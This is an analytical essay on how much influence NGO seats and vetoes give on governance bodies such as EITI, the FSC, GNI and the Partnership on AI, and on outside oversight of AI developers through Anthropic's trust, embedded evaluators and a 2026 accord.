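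Civil-society members can also block a decision on EITI's board by staying away. A decision needs 13 votes however many members attend, so an absence has the same effect on the total as a no vote. The board also cannot decide anything unless at least one civil-society member is present, so a boycott by all five and their alternates would halt it. The Global Fund board could carry on without its civil-society members. But EITI's board may require a constituency to replace someone who misses two meetings in a row.

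The chair's discretion weakens the veto. The articles don't specify how much disagreement consensus allows, and they give members no right to demand a vote. A chair who thinks the objectors will give way can keep looking for consensus, and the objectors then have to decide how long to hold out.

### Ethiopia's admission

In 2010 the EITI board postponed a decision on Ethiopia's application because of a 2009 law that sharply limited the work of independent organisations. Civil-society board members had argued that the law broke EITI's requirement that such organisations be free to take part, and they got the result they wanted, apparently without having to use their votes. According to Human Rights Watch's *Ethiopia Transparency Group Should Reject Membership* (2014), the board suggested that it would not reconsider the application until the law was gone.

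Ethiopia applied again in October 2013, with the law still in force. EITI's chair, Clare Short, a former British minister, wanted the board to accept the application. In her *Open Letter on Ethiopia*, Short told three African civil-society representatives that EITI was not a human rights standard. She thought a country should be able to join if civil society had enough room to work with EITI, and the stricter test should come later, at validation. She argued that rejection would leave Ethiopian organisations with nowhere to go.

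Short also accused the objectors of double standards, since nobody had raised Guantanamo when the United States applied. This was a fair challenge to a body that already included governments with poor records. Her appeal to the "clear and united voice" of civil society inside Ethiopia was weaker. The government had jailed activists or driven them into exile, according to Human Rights Watch's *Extractive Industries Transparency Group Rewards Repression* (2014), so the organisations that remained had good reason to be careful what they said.

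The three representatives, Idrissa, Katende and Nwadishi, replied that a chair should be neutral and that their job was to consult the people who had chosen them. They reported that those people were divided. At a meeting in Pointe Noire, in the Republic of the Congo, some African NGOs had opposed Ethiopia's admission for the same reasons as in 2010. Others would accept it if Ethiopia first produced a workplan that dealt with the obstacles to civil society.

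The EITI board admitted Ethiopia on 19 March 2014. *Ethiopia's application for 'candidature' approved* (EITI, 2014) records that some members argued against this and asked the board to note their reservations, but it doesn't mention a vote. Members who ask for their reservations to be noted have usually accepted that the decision will go through, and there is no sign that the objectors threatened to vote it down.

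If the present voting rule applied in 2014, the constituency formally had a veto but may not have been united enough to use it. Even if all three African representatives had voted no, they would have needed a fourth no vote to block the decision. The disagreement in Pointe Noire makes it doubtful that all three would have voted no.

The objectors also failed to use their potential veto to secure conditions on Ethiopia's admission. Human Rights Watch reported that exiled Ethiopians and international campaigners had asked for conditions, but that the board could not agree on any. The board's decision only "recommends" that Ethiopia's national committee address the legal barriers and civil society's lack of capacity in its workplan. The more accommodating African NGOs had wanted an adequate workplan before admission, while Ethiopia still needed the board's approval.

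By July 2014 Ethiopia had updated the workplan. Marinke van Riet, a civil-society board member, asked about progress on conditions for NGOs, and a secretariat official described "many challenges", including funding, according to the minutes in EITI (2014).

Ethiopia's later record does not clearly support either side. The country published reports and went through validation in 2019, so admission did produce some of the disclosure Short had hoped for. But its last report dates from August 2021, and EITI suspended it in July 2022 for missing a deadline. Its national committee has not met since 2022, according to EITI's *The Board agreed to remove Ethiopia from the Validation schedule* (2025). EITI's register of decisions shows that the board placed Ethiopia under enhanced scrutiny in February 2026. The civil war that began in 2020 could account for much of this decline, so the decline does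 not prove the objectors right.

### Azerbaijan, and why a veto cannot punish

Azerbaijan was already a member of EITI when its government began cracking down on independent NGOs, so the EITI board had to decide whether to act against it. In July 2014 the board added a report on Azerbaijan by its Rapid Response Committee to the agenda. In March 2017 it suspended Azerbaijan because the government had not done enough to let civil society work freely, and Azerbaijan left EITI the next day.

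Civil society's veto could at most have stopped the board from declaring that Azerbaijan met the requirements; it could not have caused the country's suspension. Under the current rule, the five civil-society members would need eight other votes to suspend a country, including at least two from companies and three from countries. A member country keeps its status until the board acts, so deadlock usually helps a government that NGOs want punished.

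The board can change this by deciding on a penalty in advance. If a country faces suspension on a set date unless the board clears it, four civil-society members can refuse to clear the country, and the suspension takes effect without another vote. Natural Resource Governance Institute's *EITI Should Do Better to Protect Civic Space*, which one of its authors signed on behalf of all the civil-society representatives on the board, proposes a similar approach, in which clearly defined warning signs would trigger some responses automatically or nearly so.

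Critics complained in 2026 that EITI already had enough tools, from letters and visits to suspension and expulsion, but often lacked the political will to use them. They wrote that when the national committee in the Philippines broke down in 2022, the board ignored even its own civil-society members. In January 2026 a delegation went to Guyana without the board's civil-society representatives, none of whom could join.

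The representatives also reject the idea that joining EITI normally gives NGOs more freedom, saying the evidence shows that "this is most often not the case". Their claim undercuts one of Short's arguments for admitting Ethiopia, although they have an interest in stricter rules.

Suspension has limits because a government that dislikes it can leave. Azerbaijan had already left EITI when it detained the economist Gubad Ibadoghlu. EITI's chair wrote to the country's president, but EITI could no longer threaten to suspend Azerbaijan.

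### The dispute over civil society's seats in Lima

Whoever chooses the civil-society members determines whether they will use the veto. EITI's constituencies nominate their own candidates, but a meeting of all the members elects the board. In Lima in February 2016, a sixth candidate appeared on civil society's list for its five seats. More than 100 civil-society representatives boycotted the members' meeting in protest.

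Publish What You Pay (2016), a worldwide coalition of NGOs campaigning for openness about mining and oil revenue, had organised the nominations. It said the sixth candidate lacked broad support in the constituency and that adding the name had broken the agreed procedure. Civil society sent one person into the meeting to explain that the rest would attend if the name came off the list. Short, the chair, went ahead without them. The organisation that had nominated the sixth candidate withdrew the name during the meeting, too late for the others to return, according to the coalition.

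The boycott kept the candidate off the board but did not stop the meeting. Under the 2023 articles, a members' meeting needs at least a third of the members from each constituency, so one constituency could prevent a quorum if all its members stayed away. Publish What You Pay says only that a majority of the civil-society members boycotted the meeting, so enough may have attended to meet such a requirement.

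These articles would also give civil society a veto inside the meeting. The three constituencies have equal voting power, and a resolution needs two-thirds of all votes cast and one-third of the votes cast by each constituency. If each constituency casts 60 votes, countries and companies can reach the overall threshold of 120 by all voting yes, but 41 no votes from civil society would still block the resolution.

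This veto is poorly suited to an election, because blocking every candidate would not put the preferred five in office. The sitting board members' terms end when the meeting does, so a blocked election could leave EITI with no board, and therefore no civil-society board members.

One seat was worth fighting over. If all five civil-society members are independent of governments and companies, an opponent has to persuade two of them to support a motion. If one seat goes to a candidate who already agrees with the opponent, the opponent has to persuade only one of the other four, who can block the motion only if they all refuse to support it.

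But the procedure that civil society defended gave a great deal of power to one coalition, Publish What You Pay. EITI's guidelines encouraged anyone who wanted a civil-society seat to contact it. For the 2016 selection, the coalition set up a committee with equal numbers of coalition members and outsiders, and three of the ten nominees for full and alternate seats came from unaffiliated organisations.

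Another selection committee was less balanced. According to Publish What You Pay's *Report of the civil society nominations committee*, two of the committee's four members sat on the coalition's global steering committee, a third had held a senior post in the coalition, and the fourth was a sitting civil-society member of EITI's board. An NGO without ties to the coalition or the board could reasonably have wanted another way onto the ballot. But if the other constituencies had chosen between civil society's candidates, they could have favoured the one least likely to oppose them.

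### When companies can block too

EITI's rules worked against civil society in 2021, when it wanted to remove someone from the board. The American branch of Publish What You Pay complained that a company representative had been involved in lobbying against mandatory disclosure rules in the United States. He was an alternate board member for Exxon, according to a statement by the civil-society board members that the Kazakh organisation Echo published.

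The board held an extraordinary meeting on 30 June. Its chair, Helen Clark, announced that there was no consensus on removing the representative and closed the complaint, according to Publish What You Pay's *EITI civil society board members express disappointment in decision not to progress* (2021). Under the current voting rule, five of the six company members could have blocked his removal by themselves, but the published accounts do not show that they did, or that the board voted.

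The American branch then suspended its participation in the civil-society constituency until EITI agreed to hold companies accountable. The suspension put little direct pressure on the companies, because civil society still had five board members and the Exxon representative kept his position. Oxfam America's *EITI falters on corporate accountability* reported that in October the board did not discuss the sanctions NGOs had called for against companies that failed to meet EITI's standards.

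The NGOs later made some progress through a committee. Olena Pavlenko, a Ukrainian civil-society member, chaired the board's Governance Committee between 2023 and 2026. In that time it completed a system for assessing whether companies follow EITI's principles, according to DiXi Group's *Olena Pavlenko re-elected to the Board of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*. The 2021 complaint had not produced such a system. DiXi Group, which is Pavlenko's own think tank, doesn't say whether a company that does badly would face a penalty.

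### The FSC's three chambers

Members of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) belong to an economic chamber for companies, an environmental chamber, or a social chamber that includes trade unions and indigenous peoples' organisations. The chambers have equal voting power. Members vote directly on motions at a general assembly, where civil society has two vetoes, one through the environmental chamber and one through the social chamber.

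To pass, a motion must meet three conditions under the rules of procedure in FSC (2025). Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power must vote. More than half of the votes in each chamber, excluding abstentions, must be in favour. The motion also needs two-thirds of the votes across all three chambers.

Suppose each chamber casts 100 votes. If the economic and social chambers are unanimously in favour but the environmental chamber splits 49 to 51, the motion has 249 of 300 votes and still fails. A motion with 60 votes in every chamber also fails, because it has only 60% overall. EITI's threshold within each constituency is lower. A motion there can pass with support from two of the five civil-society members, or 40%.

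An organised minority can sometimes block an FSC motion more easily by not voting than by voting no. If members with 60% of a chamber's voting power usually take part, opponents who hold 10% can deny the motion a quorum by staying away. They would need 30% to defeat it by voting no. The tactic is unreliable because the organisers can extend the voting period to find more voters. A member who formally abstains counts towards the quorum, so abstaining does not help the boycott.

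The FSC says it aims for consensus, which it defines as "the absence of sustained opposition" and which doesn't require unanimity. In practice, a motion that meets the three conditions counts as consensus. This lets the FSC avoid endless negotiation and prevents one member from holding up all the others, as a government can in the Kimberley Process.

### The 2025 assembly

The rules of the latest assembly, held in Panama City from 26 to 31 October 2025, left little room for bargaining over the text. Members could not submit new motions that week. Each chamber could select one motion for amendment, provided it had already been negotiated at length and only final details remained. The amendment also needed the support of ten members from every chamber, all attending in person.

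Under these rules, members tend to compromise in the months before the assembly. Those who draft a motion know they need a majority in each chamber and will have little chance to change the text later, so they have a strong reason to remove anything one chamber might reject. This makes the motion more likely to pass, but a strict forest rule may be much weaker by the time anyone votes on it.

The FSC's agenda-setting process protects the chambers less than its voting rule does. Members rank policy motions in a survey beforehand, and the assembly considers them in that order after dealing with changes to the statutes. Motions it does not reach lapse. Every member's ranking counts equally, so the chamber with the most members has the most influence over the order. A chamber could therefore be able to block other chambers' motions but unable to get its own to a vote.

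FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists a motion for the 2025 assembly on the criteria for assigning new members to chambers. As with the disputed seat in Lima, the criteria matter because organisations close to the timber industry could weaken the environmental chamber's veto if they were able to join it. Another motion concerned adherence to the FSC's policy on which companies it will associate with.

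It is harder to find out how often a chamber has used its veto. FSC's *Motions Outcome* lists which motions from an earlier round passed, failed or never came to a vote. But a motion can fail because one chamber rejected it or because it fell short of two-thirds overall, so a failure alone does not show that NGOs or companies blocked it.

### Why Greenpeace left the FSC

Greenpeace International, a founding member of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), let its membership lapse in March 2018. It said it no longer trusted the FSC to protect forests consistently, particularly in countries with weak governance. The FSC said it regretted the decision. Greenpeace International gave up a vote when it left, unlike Global Witness, which had only been an observer in the Kimberley Process.

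The veto did little to address Greenpeace's complaint. A chamber can block a motion that would weaken the FSC's rules, but it has no vote on whether a particular forest gets a certificate. Independent auditors decide that, and the company that wants the certificate pays for the audit. The environmental chamber cannot use its veto to stop auditors from applying a good rule badly.

Environmental NGOs would have to pass a motion of their own to tighten the audits, and that would require a majority in the economic chamber. The FSC's board and secretariat would then have to carry out the motion. They cannot alter it, but their only deadline is a "reasonable timeframe". An NGO can therefore help write strict rules and still be associated with certificates it would have refused.

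Greenpeace International's departure also had a drawback for the members who stayed. The environmental chamber kept its share of the voting power, and so its formal veto, but Greenpeace no longer had a say in how the chamber used it. A chamber that loses its most critical members may be more willing to accept a weak compromise.

### How much the veto is worth

Constituency vetoes have not caused the deadlock that a few governments can create in the Kimberley Process. On the EITI board, five of the six implementing countries would have to refuse to support a motion to block it by themselves. But a constituency therefore has to be nearly united to use its veto, and NGOs often disagree about tactics even when they share an aim.

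The veto is most useful when a stronger party needs the body's approval, as Ethiopia did before its admission. The civil-society members could have refused their votes until Ethiopia produced an adequate workplan, at the risk that Ethiopia would give up on joining and its NGOs would lose whatever protection EITI could offer them. Once the board had admitted the country, they needed a majority to end its membership.

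The threat of a veto may have improved many texts without leaving any record. Pavlenko describes EITI as a place where governments, companies and civil society listen to one another and build policy by consensus. People who expected to lose every argument would be less likely to serve a second term. But in 2026 the civil-society representatives, including Pavlenko, complained that the board often failed to protect the NGOs on which EITI depends. They have been asking EITI to require, rather than only expect, its national committees to monitor conditions for civil society.

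That request will test what civil-society members can get in return for not using their veto. EITI expects to revise its standard by 2028. The board that will oversee the work took office around the time of the 2026 global conference, held in Brussels according to *FG Recommits to EITI, Vows Tighter Oil Revenues Oversight* (Addeh, 2026). If the revision comes to a vote, four civil-society members could block it until it includes the stronger monitoring rule. Blocking it would also delay any other improvements in the revision and leave the weaker rule in place in the meantime.

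## Have NGOs fared better on bodies that deal with technology companies and AI?

NGOs have fared little better with technology companies than with governments. Between 2013 and 2020 they left three bodies that dealt with such companies, and all three carried on without them. NGOs can now speak at AI summits but have no part in the decisions. The newest arrangements inside AI developers let outsiders look at what a company is doing but give them no right to stop it.

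The three bodies gave NGOs different powers. The Global Network Initiative has voting directors from NGOs. The US Commerce Department's talks on facial recognition were open to anyone. The Partnership on AI gives non-profits half the seats on its board, but the board has no say in what the Partnership publishes.

### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is a group of technology companies, NGOs, investors and academics founded in 2008 to protect privacy and free expression online. In 2006, trust between internet companies and human rights groups was very low. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data about the journalist Shi Tao, which led to his arrest, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. Companies that join GNI agree to let independent assessors examine how they handle government demands for data or censorship.

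NGOs have considerable voting power on the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Under GNI's *Governance Charter*, last revised in April 2024, the board first tries to reach consensus. If it fails, major decisions need the support of two-thirds of the full board and at least half of each constituency. These decisions include finding that a company complies with GNI's principles, expelling a member and changing the charter. The table shows how these thresholds work when every seat is filled.

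| Group | Directors | Yes votes needed | Refusals that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| NGOs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole board, with the chair | 13 | 9 | 5 |

Any two of the three NGO directors can block a major decision without an ally. As on the EITI board, staying away has the same effect as voting no. (The investor can block alone, because half of one seat still comes to one vote.)

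The rules may have been different in October 2013, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, left GNI, which it had helped found. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had recently leaked documents about American surveillance of internet services. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) wrote that companies could not discuss the secret orders they had received from the US government, so it could no longer sign joint statements that relied on what companies told other members about their security. It also doubted that even an independent audit would uncover what a government had done in secret.

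In its letter, EFF acknowledged that many people in the industry disliked the government's interference, and it credited GNI with making companies more aware of the risks of censorship and surveillance. It did not accuse the companies of bad faith. A blocking vote would not have solved EFF's problem, because a director needs to know what a company did to vote on whether it behaved well.

GNI replied that it looked forward to working with EFF "outside our formal structure", according to Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*. It agreed that government secrecy constrained companies and said it was calling for more openness. It also pointed out that it had just admitted six new members and observers, including LinkedIn and the writers' organisation PEN America.

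Three months later, GNI published its assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo and found that all three were making a good-faith effort to follow its principles. In its announcement, *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (2014), GNI conceded the gap that EFF had described. Assessors had been unable to examine how the companies responded to US national security requests, because American law prohibited disclosure.

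Human Rights Watch, which had stayed on GNI's board, defended the assessments but acknowledged the same gap. Human Rights Watch (2014) described a case in which a government asked a company to block search results for a news story. The company asked for the legal basis, got no answer and left the results up. Readers could not check the report's examples because it did not name the companies.

Human Rights Watch also suggested that assessors work around the secrecy by checking whether a company challenged gag orders in court, protected its services by technical means and lobbied to change surveillance law. None of these required the company to reveal a secret order. This was a good reason to remain a member, since members could press for these tests. But assessors would still have to infer how a company handled secret orders from its public behavior.

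The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also left GNI, after EFF did. It announced its departure in February 2016 in *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), the same week that seven telecom companies joined GNI as observers on terms the board had approved the previous December.

### The Commerce Department's talks on facial recognition

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, began talks on a voluntary but enforceable code of conduct for companies that use facial recognition.

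Privacy groups had no reserved seats in these talks. NTIA's notice of the final meeting, *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Code of Conduct* (2016), describes an open, "consensus-driven" process and gives no voting rule. Anyone could attend, and NTIA streamed the meeting online. The groups could speak, propose text and join working groups on the same footing as the companies' trade associations, but in the end "consensus" did not require their agreement.

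The talks broke down over consent. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology told Next TV (*Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*) that consumer groups first proposed that companies should, with exceptions, ask permission before using facial recognition on someone. The industry did not agree, so the groups offered a narrower rule, which also failed. They asked that people at least be able to walk down a public street without being identified by name by a company they had never heard of.

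On 16 June 2015, nine advocates announced that they were leaving. They said in a joint statement published by EFF (2015) that after 16 months the industry's representatives could not agree on "any concrete scenario" that called for a person's permission. In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, Grant (2015) attributed this to companies having no incentive to agree to anything that might limit their business.

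NTIA said it was disappointed but would keep holding meetings for those who wanted them. A working group would take up the hardest privacy questions. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, participants agreed to end the talks on 15 June 2016, and "a group of stakeholders" reached consensus on best practices.

The result, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, was much weaker than an enforceable code. It lets companies decide how to apply each guideline, on the grounds that uses of the technology vary too widely for detailed rules. It "encourages" companies to consider whether people have enrolled voluntarily, but does not recommend that they get consent. It excludes all police and military uses, as well as systems that look for shoplifters.

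The groups' departure may not have made the text much worse. In a post about leaving, EFF quoted an industry participant who thought companies could agree without the privacy groups on transparency, notice, data security and some control over the sharing of facial data. The final text covers those four subjects and not much else. In 2016 the companies offered close to what one of them had expected a year earlier, and 16 months of argument from the privacy groups had not moved them further.

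Like civil society's veto at EITI, a veto here would have let the groups block the document but not force the other side to act. Without a code, companies could keep using facial recognition as existing law allowed.

The groups that had left the talks continued to comment on them. NTIA's record includes a statement from Bedoya and several of these groups, alongside statements from the trade associations. On the day the talks ended, the Consumer Federation of America said in its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) that the recommendations' one merit was to show why the United States needed privacy laws.

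### The Partnership on AI

Large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, formed the non-profit Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016. By 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of which were non-profit, civic or human rights groups.

Equal representation on the Partnership on AI's board gives NGOs less power than it might suggest. According to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*, its bylaws require as many directors from non-profit organisations as from companies, but the directors approve only the general research strategy, not the content of individual projects. Partners contribute to the work but may "never individually dictate" it. An NGO therefore cannot insist on a conclusion, just as Amazon cannot rewrite a paper on facial recognition.

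Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) as a partner in about 2019 and resigned in October 2020. It had hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding companies accountable for harm to human rights. In its resignation letter, it said that civil society's role in PAI was shrinking and that it had not seen PAI change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically.

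Access Now and PAI also disagreed about facial recognition. Access Now wanted a ban on biometric technology that makes mass surveillance possible. PAI had published an educational resource on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. PAI would have had great difficulty agreeing to a ban because its members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known sellers of the technology.

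PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said its work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies but declined to name those that had taken part, so outsiders could not check the claim. On facial recognition, she said PAI took positions case by case, where it thought it could have the most effect.

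Amazon and Microsoft had already announced temporary moratoriums on selling facial recognition to American police a few months earlier, in June 2020, during very large protests in the United States. The timing suggests that the protests influenced them more than PAI did. Several of PAI's NGO members, including the American Civil Liberties Union and EFF, had led or supported campaigns for bans in cities, state legislatures and Congress. They could do this while remaining in PAI, so a partner did not have to resign, as Access Now did, to keep its own position.

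PAI continued to grow after Access Now left, and had 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024, according to its annual report (Partnership on AI, 2025). At some point it also announced a plan to expand its board to 18 members to better reflect the variety of its partners, though this may not have been a response to Access Now's departure.

### Speaking at summits and at the UN

NGOs had speaking slots but no vote at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the latest in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley in Britain. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Indian government set up working groups, accredited events before the summit and put civil-society sessions on the main programme. But little connected these discussions to the summit's declaration, which more than 90 countries signed.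 The organisers excluded civil society on the day the Prime Minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

NGOs had even less room to participate at Bletchley. At the Paris summit, they could join working groups, which varied in influence, but they had restricted access to the main event. Hickok and colleagues conclude that organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but largely exclude it from setting agendas and making decisions.

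Two of the four authors work for GNI and the other two for a research centre in Delhi. Both organisations have an interest in larger roles for groups like theirs. But they also had some reason to praise the new openness, because they had benefited from it as organisers of their own event alongside the summit, held for more than 400 people. That makes their criticism more credible.

A vote at these summits might not achieve much. The commitments are voluntary, no secretariat carries them from one host to the next, and nobody formally checks whether governments and companies have kept them. Hickok and colleagues therefore want a permanent framework, a way to track commitments, and a larger role for NGOs. Without the framework and tracking, an NGO could help write a commitment and have nowhere to complain when a government broke it.

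The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, and NGOs have no vote on either. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which consists of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them. NGO employees can be members, but no seats are reserved for civil society. The panel's reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

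The General Assembly scheduled the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for governments and other interested groups, for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. NGOs can contribute to the discussion, but only governments negotiate common positions. The NGOs' role is roughly that of observers in the Kimberley Process, but without the working groups through which those observers regularly take part in drafting.

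### Outside power inside AI developers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets a group of outsiders elect and remove part of its board. They are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that carries this power. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, the part of the board they elect grows in stages until it is a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and select their own successors.

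The trust is only loosely comparable to a civil-society seat. Some of the first trustees ran charities, but they served as individuals, and NGOs did not choose them and could not replace them. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, whereas two NGO directors on the GNI board can block a change to the charter that gives them their votes.

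The trust has appointed at least two directors. Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, was appointed in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both are experienced technology executives whom Anthropic's management might well have chosen itself, so their appointments do not show that the trustees have acted against the company's wishes. There would be better evidence of the trust's independence if it appointed a director whom management opposed, or if a trust-appointed majority delayed a profitable model over safety concerns.

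Even if the trust chose a majority of the directors, the trustees would have no direct say over a particular training run. Directors can replace the chief executive or refuse to approve a plan, but they owe their duties to the company and learn about its models mainly from its staff.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI. On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, a board committee at each company and an external auditor.

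An outside evaluator may have access, a right to publish or a right of consent, and having one does not imply having another. Access lets the evaluator inspect a model or a company's records. A right to publish lets it share its findings without the company's permission. If the evaluator has a right of consent, the company may not go ahead until the evaluator agrees.

An evaluator embedded in a company gets only access. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the company, but it can warn the public only if its contract allows this, and it can delay a release only if the company has agreed to wait. The accord's auditor is similarly limited, because a voluntary promise gives it no legal power to delay a release. A company that signed the accord can also reconsider when a competitor is about to release a better model.

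Who hires the evaluator also matters. Companies in GNI negotiate the assessors' fees themselves, although GNI accredits the assessors and any member can question their independence. An evaluator that depends on one developer for income and access has reason to be careful about what it writes, even when its contract lets it write anything.

### Is access with freedom to publish worth more than a vote?

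The great advantage of freedom to publish is that an evaluator can release a serious finding without first finding allies, as a director in a minority must. Publication also lets outsiders judge a disagreement, whereas GNI's charter forbids members to disclose even that a confidential discussion took place.

The events around EFF's resignation support this view. According to Human Rights Watch, eight large technology companies, four of them GNI members, began campaigning for surveillance reform after Snowden's disclosures, and some challenged secrecy orders in court. For five years, NGOs had met confidentially with several of these companies without learning what the leaks revealed. But Snowden took the documents without permission, and he exposed governments as well as companies. A contracted evaluator may never see anything comparable.

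Publicity did much less in the facial recognition talks. The privacy groups could speak freely and reporters covered their departure, but the companies still refused to accept a consent rule. Neither NTIA nor the groups could force them to, and Congress had not passed the privacy law the government wanted. A published finding has the most effect when a regulator, a court or a large customer is ready to act on it.

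A report on a model can also come too late, because by the time it is published the company may have sold the model to millions of people or had a copy stolen. A right of consent requires the developer to persuade the evaluator before proceeding, whereas an evaluator who can only issue a report must persuade others to intervene.

Governments can restrict either power by imposing secrecy. If an AI developer does classified work for an army, the law may prevent it from showing that work to an evaluator and the evaluator from describing it. An evaluator with a right of consent could at least refuse to approve what it had not seen. The NGOs on GNI's board were in a somewhat similar position in January 2014, when the board found the companies compliant even though the law kept assessors from seeing national security requests. If the present voting rule already applied, two of the NGOs could have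 withheld that finding until the law let assessors see the requests.

The NGOs' choice was understandable, because the companies could not change the law and a refusal would have punished them for the US government's secrecy. An NGO that holds a key over AI compute could face the same choice while a developer waits to start a training run.

When a company can correct an ordinary product's faults after release, access and a firm right to publish are probably more useful to an NGO than one vote on a board where it would usually lose. But publication is a poor substitute for a right of consent when a step is irreversible. An evaluator with that right would still need enough access to know what it was approving, which the companies' September 2026 pledges could provide if kept.

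## How can a token seat be told from an influential one?

To tell an influential seat from a token one, it helps to ask whether the person in it gets papers in time, places items on the agenda, changes texts, stops decisions, publishes dissent and keeps the seat after opposing someone powerful. Counting seats cannot show which ones affect a body's decisions.

The table turns these questions into things an outsider could check.

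| Test | What to check | Sign of a token seat |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | When the NGO and the governments each received a draft | The NGO sees the draft after governments have settled it |
| Agenda | Which items the NGO proposed and which the body discussed | The body discusses only what its officials had planned |
| Texts | The first draft, the NGO's amendments and the final version | The amendments that pass commit nobody to anything |
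| Decisions | Proposals that failed, or that sponsors withdrew, after the NGO objected | No objection has ever delayed a proposal |
| Dissent | The minutes and the NGO's own statements | Confidentiality rules or fear keep objections private |
| Survival | What happened to the seat and its funding after a dispute | The body replaces its critics or cuts their funding |

The results depend on the seat's powers. NGOs on the UNAIDS board cannot vote, so their seats can fail the test on decisions without being tokens. They do better on the tests on the agenda and texts. Even members who can vote cannot stop a decision that is never put to a vote, such as the Global Fund's grant cuts of 2025.

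The survival test works only if there has been a dispute. An NGO that never opposes a powerful member will probably keep its seat for years, whether or not it has any influence.

### How many bodies give affected people a seat?

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 international initiatives in which companies, NGOs and sometimes governments set voluntary standards, including EITI, the FSC and GNI. Almost all had both companies and NGOs on their governing bodies. Only five (13%) had members from affected communities, such as farm workers or people who live near a mine, and these members were never a majority.

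MSI Integrity, a research organisation that grew out of a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, studied multistakeholder initiatives for ten years. Its staff interviewed hundreds of people, read more than 1,500 pages of rules and observed meetings, and concluded that the initiatives had failed to hold companies to account. NGOs generally needed companies' support to pass a major reform, and opponents could delay it while the NGOs used up their limited time and money.

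The count of seats is more reliable than this verdict. It comes from a database of initiatives. *The New Regulators?* (2017), by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, describes an earlier version that covered 45 initiatives. Two researchers separately recorded each initiative's features from its website, and a third resolved differences. Ten initiatives then sent corrections or clarifications. But the researchers recorded only whether a rule existed, not whether anyone followed it.

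The verdict relies more on MSI Integrity's own judgement. When MSI Integrity published the report, it was about to start promoting businesses that workers and communities own and run, so it had some interest in declaring the older model a failure.

In the 2017 data, civil society was the largest group on 18 of 43 governing bodies and industry was the largest on 16, but the most lopsided bodies favoured industry. On three of them, which dealt with toys, timber and palm oil, companies had at least four times as many seats as any other group, and no voting rule offset this. Even where NGOs held the most seats, they could not stop companies from leaving a voluntary scheme.

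Health partnerships show a similar pattern. Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée (2018) examined the boards of 18 of the largest in late 2017 in *Civil society participation in global public private partnerships for health*. On average, NGOs and affected communities held 10.3% of the seats, while the private sector held 23.7%. Four boards had no NGO or community members at all. Only 7 of the 274 board members represented patients or other affected people, and two of the seven were doctors.

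These averages combine very different bodies. The private sector held 57% of the seats at the TB Alliance, which develops drugs, and 5% at the Global Fund, which pays for programmes. Companies have expertise that a drug developer needs, so a low NGO share there may matter less than on a body that distributes grants.

In their own documents, 15 of the 18 partnerships described civil society as helping to carry out programmes, and ten expected it to help raise money. Only eight mentioned influence on global decisions, and five mentioned a watchdog role.

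Two other surveys found few formal places for civil society. *Civil Society Inclusion in a New Financial Intermediary Fund*, by the American health policy organisation KFF, found that six of 14 global health institutions reserved board seats for civil society, and five of those six gave the seats votes. Civil society held between 3.5% and 15% of the seats on those six boards. The Global Fund had the highest share, with three seats out of twenty. UN agencies and some funds housed at the World Bank were the least likely to give civil society a formal role, though KFF identified UNAIDS as the main exception.

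*Boards for All?* (Global Health 50/50, 2022) covered a larger sample of 146 health organisations, with 2,014 board seats in total. It found information about how 111 of them decide who sits on their boards. Of these, 23 had targets for gender parity, and even fewer had measures to include civil society or affected communities.

All these studies count seats or rules, so they can show that a group is absent but not what it achieves when it is present.

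### Does access bring influence?

NGOs with more access to an international organisation report more influence over it. For *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015) approached 900 NGOs in 2011 and 2012 and received 423 completed questionnaires. The NGOs dealt with the UN's central bodies, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States. The survey counted business associations as NGOs.

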